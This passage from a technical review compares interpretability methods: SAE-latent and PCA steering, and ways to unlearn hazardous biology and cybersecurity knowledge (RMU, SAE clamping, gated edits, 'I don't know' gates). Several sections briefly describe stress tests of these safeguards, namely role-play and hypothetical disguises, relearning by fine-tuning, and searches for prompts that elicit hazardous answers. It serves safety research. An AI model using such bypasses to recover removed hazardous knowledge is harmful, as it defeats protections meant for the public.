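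For each pair, they clamped the latent to 20 different strengths while the model answered 20 instructions. They used some of the instructions to choose the best strength and the others to test it, and repeated this with different splits. On several forums, the average steering score was about as high as the LoRA score from AxBench, but prompting still did better.

Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their method on layer 32 and seven of the forums, but it also worked at layer 17 and on other forums. They also tested 100 random latents with their original descriptions. These scored about as low as in AxBench, so a more lenient test is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

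Tuning the strength for each latent doesn't explain the difference from AxBench either. AxBench also tuned the strength for every concept, though Jørgensen and Hansen believe it used one strength for all latents. Jørgensen and Hansen did use more instructions to choose each strength, which should make the choice more reliable. Clamping isn't an obvious advantage either, since its average steering score in AxBench was 0.088, against 0.165 for addition.

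A larger difference is the choice of concepts. AxBench started with 500 concepts and needed a direction for each. Jørgensen and Hansen searched about 131,000 latents and many tags for the pairs that matched best, so they could ignore any tag without a good latent. Prompting also scored higher on these tags than on AxBench's descriptions, so the tags seem to be easier targets. LoRA might have scored higher on them as well, but Jørgensen and Hansen took its scores from AxBench, where it was trained on other concepts at slightly different layers. To show that SAEs match LoRA, they would have to train LoRA on the same tags and include the tags for which they found no good latent.

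The selected latents still steered better than random ones when both kept their original descriptions, so easier names explain only part of their advantage. The selection had also found latents with stronger effects. Surprisingly, this was true even without the output score, which made only a modest difference. In AxBench, by contrast, choosing latents by labelled score had not helped at all. The results may differ because AxBench had to accept the best available latent for each concept, even if the match was poor. When a latent matches a tag almost perfectly, its encoder and decoder may be more likely to represent the same thing.

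The method may not work on other models. Jørgensen and Hansen couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a public set of SAEs. Even on Gemma, some successful edits were of little practical use. When they asked how to say "good evening" in French and amplified a latent for alcohol, the model answered correctly and then warned against excessive drinking, which scored 1.5 out of 2. A latent for China changed an answer about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, into a guide to Beijing, which scored 0 because it didn't answer the question.

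Jørgensen and Hansen call this kind of steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful in research than in products. Researchers can use it to check whether a latent is named correctly. A latent that is active on posts tagged "baseball" might detect something else those posts have in common. If amplifying it makes the model write about baseball in answers to unrelated questions, the name is much more likely to be right.

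## Principal components as steering directions

PCA takes much less compute than an SAE, since it needs only a set of activations and one standard matrix calculation. In AxBench, however, it steered about as badly as a linear probe, probably because activations often vary most along directions that have little to do with the target. PCA did this poorly although its first component would seem better suited to steering than a probe, since activations do vary along it and it therefore resembles a pattern more than a filter.

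### When the first component is the concept

PCA starts from the covariance matrix Σ of the centred activations. The variance along a direction *d* of length 1 is *d*ᵀΣ*d*, and the first component is the *d* that makes this as large as possible. It solves

Σ*d* = λ*d*

for the largest possible λ, which is also the variance along *d*.

In the earlier two-number activation, *x* = *s*(1, 0) + *n*(1, 1), *s* is the strength of the concept and *n* is the strength of an unrelated feature. If *s* has variance 1, *n* has variance 4 and the two are independent, then Σ has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 4), and the first principal component is about (0.75, 0.66). This is close to the unrelated feature's direction, which is (0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length 1, and far from the concept's direction, (1, 0). Adding the component to an activation therefore raises *n* by 0.66 and *s* by only 0.09.

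If the variance of *n* falls to 0.25, the first component becomes (0.97, 0.23). Adding it raises *s* by 0.74 and *n* by 0.23, which makes it a usable steering vector for the concept. In this example, the angle θ between the first component and the concept depends only on the ratio of the two variances:

tan 2θ = 2 Var(*n*) / Var(*s*).

The angle is 41 degrees in the first case and 13 degrees in the second, and it approaches 45 degrees, the direction of *n*, as *n* varies more.

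With thousands of dimensions, the first component matches the concept's direction if and only if two conditions hold. The activations must vary more along that direction than along any direction at right angles to it, and their position along it must be uncorrelated with their position along any of those other directions. If either condition fails, more data of the same kind can't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong direction.

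### Variance and use

A feature can vary a lot without affecting the output much. Suppose the first number in an activation represents the concept, with variance 1, and the second represents sentence length, with variance 4. The first component is (0, 1). If we multiply the first number by 3 and divide by 3 every later weight applied to it, the output is unchanged, but the concept's variance becomes 9 and the first component becomes (1, 0). The same computation can therefore have different principal components, depending on the scale at which the model stores each feature. Transformers normalise activations between layers, so this rescaling isn't exact in a real model, but their weights can still amplify a feature that varies little or suppress one that varies a lot.

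Difference in means doesn't have this problem. If the positive and negative means differ by (2, 0) before the rescaling, they differ by (6, 0) after it. The later weights are three times smaller, so adding the vector has the same effect on the output in both cases.

### Four ways to run PCA

Researchers use the name PCA for methods that differ in what they analyse and in how much they use labels:

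| Variant | What PCA analyses | Use of labels for the target |
|---|---|---|
| Positive examples | Activations on texts that contain the concept | To choose the texts |
| Random pairs, or linear artificial tomography (LAT) | Differences between randomly paired activations | None in the pairing, but someone may have chosen the texts for the target |
| Matched differences | Differences between a positive and a negative version of each text | To match the pairs and set the sign |
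| Samples from one prompt | Activations on many answers to the same prompt | None |

PCA on positive examples can miss the concept because subtracting their mean removes whatever the examples have in common, including the concept's average strength. The concept can influence the first component only if its strength varies from token to token or text to text.

Adding negative examples brings the concept back, but how much depends on the mixture. If a share *p* of the examples is positive, Δ is the difference in means and Σ_w is the covariance within each class, the total covariance is

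Σ = Σ_w + *p*(1 − *p*)ΔΔᵀ.

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 when half the examples are positive and about 0.01 when 1% are, so a rare concept contributes about 1/25 as much variance as a balanced one. In AxBench, even a half-positive mixture did no better than positive examples alone, which suggests that other differences between examples produced much more variance than the concept did.

Using differences between random pairs of activations changes the principal components little, because the difference between two independent activations has twice the covariance of a single activation, and doubling a covariance matrix doesn't change its principal components. Wu and colleagues also scaled each difference to length 1, which stops a few unusually distant pairs from dominating. This may be why LAT did slightly better than plain PCA in AxBench, with a steering score of 0.127 compared with 0.105.

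Matched differences can come much closer to a supervised direction. Suppose the positive activation in every pair equals the negative one plus a constant offset *v* and some noise with covariance Σ_ε. Reversing half of the differences, like the random sign flips described earlier, stops PCA from subtracting *v* along with the average. The covariance of the differences is then about

*vv*ᵀ + Σ_ε.

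As the noise shrinks, the first component approaches *v*, the difference in means. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) uses this construction to find a direction from slow to fast thinking. It takes 4,000 pairs of responses to math problems, reverses half the differences, and uses the known order of the pairs to set the sign. EasySteer's "Center PCA" gets the same result by subtracting each pair's midpoint, which leaves two vectors of equal length and opposite direction.

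Averaging is still less sensitive to noise. Suppose *v* is (2, 0) and noise with variance 9 affects only the second number. The covariance of the reversed differences has 4 and 9 on its diagonal, so the first principal component is (0, 1), the noise direction, regardless of the number of pairs. With 100 pairs, the difference in means is (2, 0) plus an error of about 0.3 in the second number, so its cosine similarity with *v* is about 0.99. When the pairs are already labelled, PCA can therefore match difference in means on clean data but has no general advantage over it.

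### PCA against supervised methods

In AxBench, full fine-tuning scored 0.676 and PCA averaged 0.095 on Gemma-2-2B, but Wu and colleagues tested fine-tuning only on that model and on only 20 of the 500 concepts. Across both models, PCA scored less than half as much as difference in means.

It is unclear how much of PCA's steering score comes from the concept. Its highest score was 0.128, at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, but its AUROC there was 0.559, close to chance. The main results don't include a random direction tuned over the same strengths, which would show what score an irrelevant edit can get.

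PCA and LAT also became much worse detectors when Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative texts per concept, so that only about 1% were positive. Part of this fall is a property of F1, the measure they used:

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

where *TP* is the number of positives caught, *FP* the number of false alarms and *FN* the number of positives missed. A useless detector that flags every text gets an F1 of 0.67 when half the texts are positive and 0.02 when 1% are. A weak detector that catches 70% of positives and wrongly flags 30% of negatives falls from 0.70 to about 0.04. A detector that catches 95% and wrongly flags 1% still gets about 0.65 on the rare positives. The respectable F1 of a weak detector on balanced data is therefore mostly an artefact of the balance.

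Detection results outside AxBench vary by task. Beaglehole and colleagues measured F1 for LAT and for linear regression on the best single layer of Llama 3.1 8B. LAT scored 0.850 against regression's 0.887 on a dataset of true and false statements, but only 0.160 against 0.648 on toxic chat. LAT came out ahead in one case, under distribution shift. When the researchers took directions learned from hallucinated answers to questions and used them to detect hallucinations more generally, LAT was 80.1% accurate, linear regression 78.6% and logistic regression 71.0%. On the original questions, LAT had trailed both by about 15 points. Combining linear regressions from every layer raised accuracy on the shifted task to 84.0%, so a supervised method that made better use of the labels still beat LAT.

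### Means against components

The most direct test of PCA against difference in means comes from Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*. They start with a theorem. If a steering vector *v* should move each negative activation as close as possible to its positive partner, the quantity to minimise is the average of

‖*h*₊ − *h*₋ − *v*‖²,

and the best *v* is the average of *h*₊ − *h*₋. This is the familiar fact that a mean minimises squared error. It makes difference in means the best constant shift between two sets of activations, but not necessarily the best way to change the output, since the error counts every dimension equally whether or not later layers use it.

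They then steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model from 2023 towards and away from seven behaviours, including refusal, wealth seeking and accepting correction. All methods used the same pairs, layer and position. The table shows how often the model chose the answer that displayed the behaviour, averaged over the seven:

| Source of the vector | Steering towards | Steering away |
|---|---|---|
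| Difference in means | 75% | 18% |
| Linear classifier | 57% | 28% |
| PCA on matched differences | 53% | 41% |
| PCA on all activations | 53% | 45% |

Difference in means moved the model's choices by 57 percentage points between the two settings, while the PCA variants moved them by only 9 to 13. On open-ended questions, difference in means did best for four behaviours and the classifier for the other three. PCA on matched differences had almost no effect on any of the seven.

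Two features of the test put PCA at a disadvantage. Im and Li centred the matched differences without reversing any, which removes the constant offset. They point out that this version is undefined when all the differences are identical. They also scaled each component to length 1 and multiplied it by at most 3, while the difference in means kept its natural length, so some PCA edits may have been too small. For willingness to accept correction, the positive and negative activations overlapped along the PCA directions, so these directions were wrong regardless of length.

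On questions where the model already favoured the desired answer, adding the difference-in-means vector lowered that answer's probability by 7 to 53 points, depending on the behaviour. The averages do not show this drop. A shift that corrects negative activations can push positive ones too far. The classifier's vector, which was much shorter, raised the probability slightly in every case.

*Annotating the Chain-of-Thought* (Chacón Menke, Phan and Kamioka, 2025) cites this study as the reason for using means instead of PCA to find directions for 20 behaviours in models' written reasoning.

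PCA comes much closer with a better construction. Xu and colleagues compared steering methods on TruthfulQA, using pairs of truthful and hallucinated answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, PCA raised multiple-choice accuracy from 50.6% to 62.7%, more than difference in means (56.8%), a linear probe (56.7%) or LoReFT (53.1%). But difference in means was slightly ahead of PCA on open-ended questions (45.9% against 45.3%), and it led on both kinds of question on a small Qwen model. PCA used the same labelled pairs as the other methods, so even its best result is not evidence that steering can do without labels.

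### Easy and hard targets

If PCA depends on the target dominating the variation, it should do well on targets that change an activation a lot and badly on subtler ones. Beaglehole and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they compared their own supervised method, the recursive feature machine, with PCA, difference in means and regression. All the methods could steer models to translate English into Mandarin, German or Spanish, with similar ratings from GPT-4o. When translating Python programs into JavaScript, PCA produced no valid translations, and the recursive feature machine did best. The ratings seem trustworthy, since 14 of 15 randomly chosen programs with top marks ran and passed at least five tests.

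In another example, they tried to make Llama 3.1 8B interpret "Newton" as the American football player Cam Newton instead of the physicist. With PCA, the model described a basketball champion with the Los Angeles Lakers, so the direction seemed to represent sport but not the person. With the recursive feature machine, the model described the right player. With linear regression, which also uses labels, it said Newton invented baseball, so labels alone were not enough.

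Results on images fit the same explanation. *SwordBench* (2026) compares ways of steering image representations and finds that supervised methods based on optimisation do best on complex real photographs. LAT does best on images with an added watermark, and PCA does best on images with added noise or blur, even though methods of this kind detect the changes less well. An added watermark or blur is probably one of the largest differences in such data, as PCA requires.

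Researchers can also choose data in which the variation of interest is large. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes PCA on vectors for 377 to 463 roles that a language model can play. Between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, explained 70% of the variance among roles. In the models' ordinary chat responses, the components of this "persona space" explained only 19 to 34% of the variance, and the rest probably reflected content and syntax. The first components from PCA on ordinary responses might therefore have reflected conversation topics rather than personas.

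### Finding axes of style

The studies so far chose a target in advance and used PCA to find a direction for it. *Sampling Reveals Style* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) instead uses PCA without a target, to find which qualities a model varies when it answers the same prompt many times. Holding the prompt fixed removes most differences in subject matter, much as a contrast pair does, so style should account for more of the remaining variation.

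Their method has four steps:

1. Generate 30 answers to one prompt, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. Average the activations over each answer's tokens at the second-to-last layer, giving 30 vectors.
3. Run PCA and keep the first two components.
4. Steer the model both ways along each component, and have another language model name the difference in one word and decide which end has more of it.

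No step uses examples labeled for a target. The researchers asked eight people who had not seen the axes which style controls they would want for each of 20 prompts. With Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the axes matched something people had requested. The axes covered 43.6% of each person's requests on average, close to the 51.7% maximum for two axes per prompt. In a separate test, raters judged the steered texts a mostly or highly accurate fit for their labels in 75.6% of ratings.

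The definition of a match was loose. Two phrases matched if their numerical representations had a similarity of at least 0.65, so "snarkiness" counted as "sarcasm", and stricter thresholds gave fewer matches. But under the same definition, components matched only 38.4% of the time when Mallavarapu and Gu ran PCA on representations of the finished texts. The components found this way mostly reflected differences in length and vocabulary. Style was therefore more prominent in the model's activations than in the text representations.

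This depended on the model. For DeepSeek-7B-Chat, only 35.3% of the axes matched a request, because the leading components mostly reflected formatting and sentence structure. The researchers suggest that style may appear in later components, which they didn't examine. This is the same failure as in the two-number example, with format in place of *n*.

*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) turned the axes into sliders in a writing program and tested it with 16 people. Each person revised five drafts with the sliders and five by typing instructions, using the same Qwen model for both. Half started with the sliders and half with typing. With the sliders, median mental demand was 2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5 for typing, and drafts took an average of 3.2 minutes instead of 5.7. People felt equally successful with both methods. Eleven of the 16 preferred the sliders, but that majority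 could easily be due to chance.

All 16 participants agreed that the sliders offered changes they wanted, but 15 said they would not have thought to request those changes in a prompt. One participant couldn't describe the change they wanted to a storm scene until they saw a slider called "Dissonance". A supervised method could have offered that slider only if someone had already thought of the concept.

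The comparison doesn't show that PCA was necessary, since sliders suggested by a designer or a language model might have worked as well. The axes also sometimes overlapped in meaning, even though principal components are at right angles. For example, the sliders for a night market scene were "Vivid", "Sensational" and "Atmosphere". When asked whether the sliders changed only what their labels described, people gave a median rating of 4.5, barely above neutral.

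Users could type the name of any quality the sliders missed. The program then had a language model write contrasting descriptions of that quality and used the difference between their mean activations as the steering direction. Mallavarapu and Gu thus switched to a supervised direction once a user had named a target. In their preliminary tests, such directions had steered more strongly than PCA's.

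## Removing knowledge: SAE edits against fine-tuned unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned specific knowledge, such as how to make a virus more contagious. Someone has to specify this knowledge in advance, usually by collecting a forget set of texts about it. Labels are therefore available, so a label-free method can't win by finding a target that nobody has named. An SAE could still have an advantage if editing a few latents disturbs the rest of the model less than fine-tuning does.

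Researchers measure how much of the unwanted knowledge a model has lost and how much of everything else it has kept. They need both measurements because a model that writes only nonsense would do well on the first, and an unedited model would do well on the second. Most studies measure the loss of unwanted knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Experts wrote the questions about topics close to hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, rather than about the hazardous knowledge itself, so that publishing the test would not help an attacker. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. To measure what the model has kept, researchers mostly use MMLU, a similar test of academic subjects.

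### Fine-tuning with representation misdirection

The usual baseline is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which *The WMDP Benchmark* introduced along with the questions. RMU fine-tunes three layers of the model. On the forget set, it pushes the activations at one layer towards a meaningless vector. On a retain set of harmless text, it keeps them where they were. If *h* is the original model's activation for a token and *h*′ is the activation in the model being trained, the two terms are

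*L*forget = average of ‖*h*′ − *cu*‖² over the forget set

*L*retain = average of ‖*h*′ − *h*‖² over the retain set,

and training minimises *L*forget + α*L*retain. Here *u* is a random direction of length 1, *c* sets the size of the push, and α sets the balance between the terms.

With *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and *c* = 10, RMU pulls the activation of every forget token towards (6, 8). If every activation reached that point exactly, the later layers would receive the same input for a sentence about anthrax as for one about smallpox. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that moving activations this way lowers the model's confidence in its next token, so that it writes wrong answers or nonsense. RMU is supervised even though its direction is random, because someone has to mark which texts to forget.

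The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after RMU on three open models:

| Model | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi 34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

The overall MMLU scores hide damage to neighbouring subjects. Zephyr kept its knowledge of college biology and computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. One reason is that the retain set was WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles too general to give RMU much information about where hazardous biology ends and ordinary biology begins. The researchers had also collected harmless biology and cybersecurity texts, but RMU worked better without them, apparently because training on related text brought back some of the unwanted knowledge.

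RMU's strength also varies by model. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, combined forgetting and preservation into one score. RMU raised this score from 0.28 to 0.40 on Mistral 7B but by at most 0.01 on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Olmo 3 7B. Their fine-tuning method, which compares the directions of activations and adjusts α during training, beat RMU on every model except Llama, where the new method scored zero. If RMU hardly works on a model, beating it there is therefore weak evidence that another method unlearns well.

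### How an SAE edit works

An SAE edit steers the model and leaves its weights alone. It has three steps:

1. Run the forget and retain sets through the model and the SAE, and measure how active each latent is on each set.
2. Keep a few latents that are active mainly on the forget set.
3. When one of these latents is active on a new text, clamp it to a negative value, −*c*.

Clamping a latent from 5 to −20 subtracts 25 times its decoder direction, provided the edit adds back the SAE's reconstruction error. The edit changes nothing on tokens where no selected latent is active.

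The SAE's training is label-free, but the second step uses the forget set, just as RMU does. To select latents, some researchers count how often each one is active, while others average its squared activity on each set and take the ratio of the two averages. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which examines models after unlearning, uses the difference instead. Suppose one latent has averages of 100 on the forget set and 50 on the retain set, and another has 4 and 0.1. The first latent ranks higher by difference (50 against 3.9), but the second ranks higher by ratio (40 against 2). The ratio is safer for avoiding side effects, but it can pick latents that are too weak to matter.

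### Early results on Gemma

In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove knowledge with SAE edits from the chat versions of two small models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. They tested only WMDP-Bio questions that the model had answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, because a guesser would rarely do so. This left 172 of the 1,273 questions for Gemma 2B.

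The first experiment used one latent in Gemma 2B that responds to text about evolution, mutation and adaptation. The latent was active on a question about antibiotic resistance in bat microbes, which the model answered correctly with a probability above 0.99. Clamping the latent to zero had no noticeable effect. Clamping it to about −20 made the model give one of the wrong answers a probability above 0.99, but hardly changed its predictions on ordinary web text. The edit worked for 19 of the 24 orderings of the answer options. A model that had lost the knowledge and was guessing would not have been so confident, so the clamp seems to have replaced one answer with another.

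Clamping a latent to zero may fail because other latents still represent the same topic, but it can be enough near the output. In the course project *sparse autoencoder feature ablation for unlearning*, zeroing a single Harry Potter latent in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B significantly impaired the model's answers about Harry Potter.

To cover more of WMDP-Bio, Farrell and colleagues clamped 10, 20 or 50 latents at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. They discarded latents active on more than about 1% of the retain tokens and kept those most often active on the forget set. The edit lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy about as far as RMU could. It did more damage than RMU to answers about history, geography, computer science and human ageing, but less to the model's predictions on web text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAEs or the methods for editing with them would have to improve a lot to match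 fine-tuning.

### Detection and disruption

The encoder determines when an SAE edit applies, and the decoder determines what the edit does. Farrell and colleagues tested these roles separately with a control that kept the encoder but clamped a random latent whenever a selected one was active. On Gemma 2 2B, the random directions removed much less knowledge and did more damage to predictions on web text, so the learned directions mattered. On the older Gemma 2B, random directions worked as well as the selected ones. The SAE may have only detected biology there, and any large change to the activations would have disrupted the answer.

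RMU may partly work the same way. Farrell and colleagues cite an analysis by Arditi and Chughtai, who recovered much of the lost knowledge by projecting a single direction out of an RMU model's activations. This suggests RMU trains a model to detect hazardous text and then overwhelm its own activations with a large vector. Knowledge can remain in a model after any of these edits, so a low test score does not prove it is gone.

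Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, made the separation of detection from disruption part of their method. Their first edit, Clamp Prime, raises the level of activity at which clamping starts, so that faint activity no longer triggers it. Their second, Refusal Clamp, uses ten selected latents only as detectors. If any of them exceeds the threshold, the edit clamps a different latent, whose automatic description links it to refusal, to −500. They compared both with RMU on the base version of Gemma 2 2B:

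| Method | WMDP-Bio | MMLU subjects | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 57.1% | 0 |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% | 0.81 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% | 0.80 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% | 0.82 |

The combined score multiplies the share of above-chance accuracy that the model keeps on MMLU by the share that it loses on WMDP-Bio. With RMU, the model keeps all of its above-chance accuracy on MMLU and loses 81% on WMDP-Bio, since (31.5 − 25)/(58.6 − 25), or about 0.19, remains. Refusal Clamp's lead of less than 0.02 is too small to mean much, especially since the table reports each method's best settings. As before, the SAE edit causes more forgetting and more side effects.

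The comparison also gave the SAE better retain data. Khoriaty and colleagues trained RMU with WikiText as its retain set but selected SAE latents by contrasting hazardous biology with harmless biology. They acknowledge that RMU may have treated biology in general as dangerous, which would make their own method look better on subjects such as human ageing. A fair test would give both methods the same retain texts. The result is hard to predict, because harmless biology might help RMU preserve neighbouring subjects but also make it remove less of the hazardous knowledge.

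Refusal Clamp seems to work as a detector followed by a large disruption, as in the random-direction control on Gemma 2B, and probably doesn't make the model refuse. Clamping to a negative value should suppress refusal if it affects refusal at all. When the researchers searched for text that would make the edited model answer hazardous questions, the model kept producing gibberish.

### Gating the whole text

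A latent for infection may be active on a few words in a history of the Black Death, and clamping it there would disturb a harmless text. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, therefore add a gate, a rule that decides from the whole text whether to edit at all. They keep the 5 or 10% of latents with the highest ratio of squared activity and choose from these the ones most active on the forget set, often 20. For each text, they then compute

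ρ = number of tokens on which a selected latent is active / number of tokens.

The edit applies only if ρ is above a threshold, normally the 95th percentile of ρ on the retain set, so it affects about 5% of the retain texts. Suppose the threshold is 0.05. A 200-token history text with a selected latent active on four tokens has ρ = 0.02, so the model processes it as usual. A 50-token question with ten such tokens has ρ = 0.2, so the edit clamps every selected latent on every token.

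Muhamed and colleagues tested this on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They used only questions that the original model answered correctly in every order, so it scores 100% on both tests. For each method, the table shows the settings with the lowest WMDP-Bio score among those that kept at least 99% of MMLU:

| Method | WMDP-Bio | MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Farrell and colleagues' clamping | 59.2% | 99.0% |
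| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| Gated clamping | 29.6% | 99.3% |

The gate accounts for most of the improvement in preserving other knowledge. Without it, strong clamps removed a similar amount of knowledge but lowered MMLU accuracy, because they applied to harmless questions too. The new selection rule lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy by 8% on average compared with Farrell and colleagues' rule at the same clamp strengths.

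However, the MMLU questions were an easy test of the gate. They covered history, geography, computer science and human ageing, so a gate that blocked nearly every biology question would have done well. For the cybersecurity test, the researchers replaced the computer science questions with biology ones, which again left out the subject closest to the knowledge being removed. RMU had done its worst damage in virology and computer security, and this experiment doesn't show whether a gate would prevent that damage.

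A second benchmark, MUSE, used texts to forget and texts to keep that were more alike. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on the Harry Potter books and on text from a fan wiki, then tried to remove knowledge of the books and keep that of the wiki. Gated clamping reduced the score for the books from 33.9 to 1.8 and raised the score for the wiki from 35.3 to 37.1, but it removed only 45% of the model's ability to reproduce passages word for word. On BBC news, where the texts to forget and to keep came from the same distribution, it lowered the score for forgotten facts from 29.5 to 0.4 and the score for the rest by about one point. These results are better evidence of precision than those on MMLU, but they are less useful for comparing clamping with fine-tuning, because RMU barely changed the model's knowledge of the books (33.9 to 32.6) and may have needed other settings.

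Because the gate is separate from the weights, it can also resist attempts to reteach the model what was removed. After fine-tuning on the WMDP-Bio questions themselves, an RMU model soon answered them again, while an RMU model with the gated clamp on top still scored close to chance. This protects only models that a company hosts, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run them without the clamp.

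### Selecting latents without a forget set

Muhamed and colleagues also tried a version with almost no supervision. They searched the latents' automatically generated descriptions for "Biology" and "Cybersecurity" and took the 20 best matches for each, without a forget or retain set. This version beat RMU and the older clamping method on both tests.

Labels still had some influence. Without retain texts, the researchers couldn't compute the usual threshold, so they tried several and reported the best, which was 60% of tokens for biology and 20% for cybersecurity. A user without test questions would not have known that the two topics needed such different thresholds. "Biology" is also much broader than the hazardous knowledge in WMDP, so the missing biology questions matter even more.

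A forget set is usually easy to collect, because a user who can name a topic can search for texts about it. Gated clamping kept WMDP-Bio accuracy below 40% with as little as 20% of the original forget and retain data, which fits the earlier calculation that choosing a good latent takes few labels. Selecting a latent by its description is most useful when the texts are too dangerous or private to share.

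### Letting an SAE guide fine-tuning

SAE directions can also help to choose which weights to change. In *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) modify RMU using two groups of decoder directions, those of the latents most active on the forget set and those of the least active. They restrict RMU's random target vector to combinations of the least active directions, so that it contains as little of the topic as possible. They also add a third loss term that penalises weight changes outside the span of the most active directions.

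They tested the method on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, with WMDP-Cyber as the target:

| Method | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6% | 56.8% | 49.2% | 43.8% |
| RMU | 27.1% | 56.0% | 47.1% | 39.8% |
| SAE-guided fine-tuning | 23.9% | 55.6% | 48.5% | 42.1% |
| Steering with one latent, strength −200 | 29.9% | 35.8% | 0% | 0% |

The model forgot more with the guided method than with RMU, and its mathematics and truthfulness were slightly better preserved. But RMU had already brought the score within about two points of the 25% expected from guessing, and a score below that isn't evidence of further forgetting. The comparison also didn't test random directions in place of the SAE's. Limiting where weights can change might help regardless of what the directions represent, and the results on Gemma 2B show that random directions can be a strong control.

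The last row of the table shows an edit without a gate. Wang and colleagues added a large negative multiple of one cybersecurity latent's direction to the activations, and the model could no longer solve school mathematics problems. The forgetting also weakened when they disguised questions about the removed knowledge as role play, stories or hypothetical scenarios. Accuracy on the disguised questions rose to between 33 and 42%, while the guided fine-tuned model stayed at 25% or below.

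### Withholding the answer

If a gate can identify which questions to block, the edit that follows can be very simple. In *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) replace the model's response with "I don't know". They train SAEs on general text and fit a sparse linear classifier to the latents' activity during responses to forget and retain questions. The classifier's inputs are how often each latent was active, its highest activity, and its highest activity in the first 64 tokens. The gate is therefore a supervised probe on label-free features.

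The side effects of such a system depend entirely on the gate's errors. If the gate misses 2% of the unwanted questions and wrongly blocks 1% of the others, the model can reveal at most 2% of the unwanted answers and give different responses to at most 1% of the other questions. These limits hold only if the replacement reveals nothing and the questions are like those used to measure the error rates. They would apply equally to a gate without an SAE.

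SAE edits lowered WMDP-Cyber accuracy to 0% on two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.5 and 1.4 points. RMU lowered WMDP-Cyber accuracy to 28.2% and 25.7%, and MMLU accuracy by 3.8 and 2.5 points. The SAE-edited models scored zero because they answered "I don't know", which is always marked wrong. A model that had forgotten the material would still get about a quarter of the answers right by guessing. The original models scored only about 32%, so they had little measurable knowledge to remove.

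Another benchmark, TOFU, helps distinguish a model that withholds an answer from one that doesn't know it. Researchers fine-tune a model on facts about invented authors, make it unlearn some of those facts, and compare it with a model that never saw them. The two count as indistinguishable if a statistical test gives a *p*-value above 0.05. Li and colleagues' method got 0.0001 on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, compared with 0.03 for RMU. A model that always refuses is thus easy to tell apart from one that never learned the facts, though a developer may not mind this for hazardous knowledge.

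The SAE did help explain some false alarms. One latent that strongly influenced the gate responded to openings such as "The correct answer is", which were common in responses to the forget questions. This latent showed that the classifier had learned a shortcut from its labels. Selecting latents by their activity on a forget set relies on the same kind of labels, so it can pick up similar shortcuts. For example, if the forget set consists of scientific papers and the retain set of Wikipedia articles, this method would select a latent for scientific prose.

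### A gated edit without an SAE

In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) get similar benefits without a dictionary. They convert each forget text into a vector with a small sentence encoder, a separate network that gives texts on similar topics similar vectors, and then cluster the texts. To find each cluster's direction, they average the main model's activations on its texts and remove the component along the average retain activation.

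The gate measures each question's cosine similarity to the centre of each cluster. If no similarity reaches 0.55, the model runs unchanged. Otherwise, the edit subtracts a multiple of the matching direction from each activation and rescales the result to the activation's original length. For instance, subtracting (0, 4) from (3, 4) gives (3, 0), which the edit rescales to (5, 0). The method involves no training for the target, but it is supervised because both the clusters and the directions come from marked texts.

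On Zephyr 7B, the gated edit lowered WMDP-Cyber accuracy from 43.1% to 26.5% and MMLU accuracy from 58.9% to 58.1%. With RMU, the accuracies were 28.2% and 57.5%, so the gated edit was slightly better on both measures. Applying one direction to every input, without the gate, destroyed all measured utility on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in TOFU, so SAE edits are not the only ones that depend on a gate.

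Turani and colleagues also tested a version that kept the gate but added an instruction to refuse when it opened, instead of rotating the activations. Both versions preserved the same utility, but the instruction hardly lowered the probability the model assigned to the correct answers. With 1% of the authors to forget, the *p*-value for the small Llama model was 0.003 with the instruction and 0.77 with the rotation. With 5% to forget, the rotation also failed the test (*p* = 0.0014), partly because a larger sample makes differences easier to detect. The gate protects other text, and the edit determines how closely the model resembles one that never learned the facts.

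### Would a supervised gate do as well?

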